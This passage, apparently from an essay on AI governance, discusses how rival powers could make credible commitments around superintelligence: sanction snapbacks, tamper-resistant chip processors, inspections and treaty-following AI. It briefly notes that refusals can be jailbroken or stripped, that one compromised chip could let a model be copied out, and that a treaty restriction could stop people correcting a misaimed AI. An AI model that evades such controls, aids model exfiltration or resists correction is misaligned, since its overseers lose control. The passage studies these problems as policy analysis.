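Some terms could be enforced automatically. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any participant start a process that would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China rejected the move. Patell and Guest imagine a similar mechanism that would disable the data centres or weapons of a country that struck first. But a mistaken or faked alarm could cripple a country that had kept its promise.

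They also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The two sides might never agree on how such a weapon should detect an attack, because each would want rules that it secretly knew how to fool. A weapon that switched off on entering another country's airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location.

For AI itself, the main proposal is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip. The processor could prove how people had used the chip, or block uses that an agreement forbade. In *Part III* of a series on this technology, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how rivals could come to trust it. The rivals could design the processor together and justify each choice to one another, or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the security measures might then add 10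 per cent to the cost of a chip instead of 5.

Inspectors would also oversee the factories and take some chips apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. This would help against a country that wants to train a large model in secret, which takes many chips. It would help much less against theft. Aarne and Petrie warn that someone might need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model out of the system.

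Chips made without the processor are another weakness, so countries would have to register existing stocks and watch for secret factories. The technology might also take several years to develop. If it worked, it could let chips run only while their owner kept paying. That would give a creditor power over a builder that still needed those chips, but less over a superintelligence that could help design new ones.

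### Contracts that AI would enforce

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would solve the commitment problem. A government could have its AI systems follow a treaty and refuse later orders to break it. It could then no longer use those systems to break its promise, even if the country became much stronger or elected a more aggressive leader.

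Patell and Guest explain why nobody can yet build an AI that reliably refuses to help its owner break the treaty. Users can often get models to do things that their developers meant them to refuse, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would have to confirm that nobody had altered the model and that no secret model existed. The model would also have to avoid inventing technology that its owner could use to break the treaty without its help, and refuse to help build a successor that lacked the restriction. A restriction strong enough to withstand all this could prevent people from correcting the AI if they had given it the wrong aims.

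Even if superintelligence could solve these problems, it could help only after the objector had consented and survived the launch, and the builder might then refuse to be bound. Until the builder signs an unbreakable contract, it can break its promise to sign one. If the objector saw a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and an even chance that a surviving builder would bind itself, it would put its chance of being paid at about 43 per cent, just below the 44 per cent it needed to accept a deferred payment of 45.

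Weaker AI systems might help sooner, because using them would not require anyone to launch a superintelligence first. They could search satellite images for hidden data centres or check training records, which would reduce the cost of inspections. In Gan's example, halving that cost supports cooperation for another 13 months. However, the same systems might also help a cheat hide.

A builder could also try to demonstrate a treaty-following AI before asking for consent. To convince the objector, the builder would have to show that a more capable successor would keep obeying the treaty when its owner ordered otherwise and nobody was watching. This would address much of the objector's fear of losing control, so the two would have less left to bargain over.
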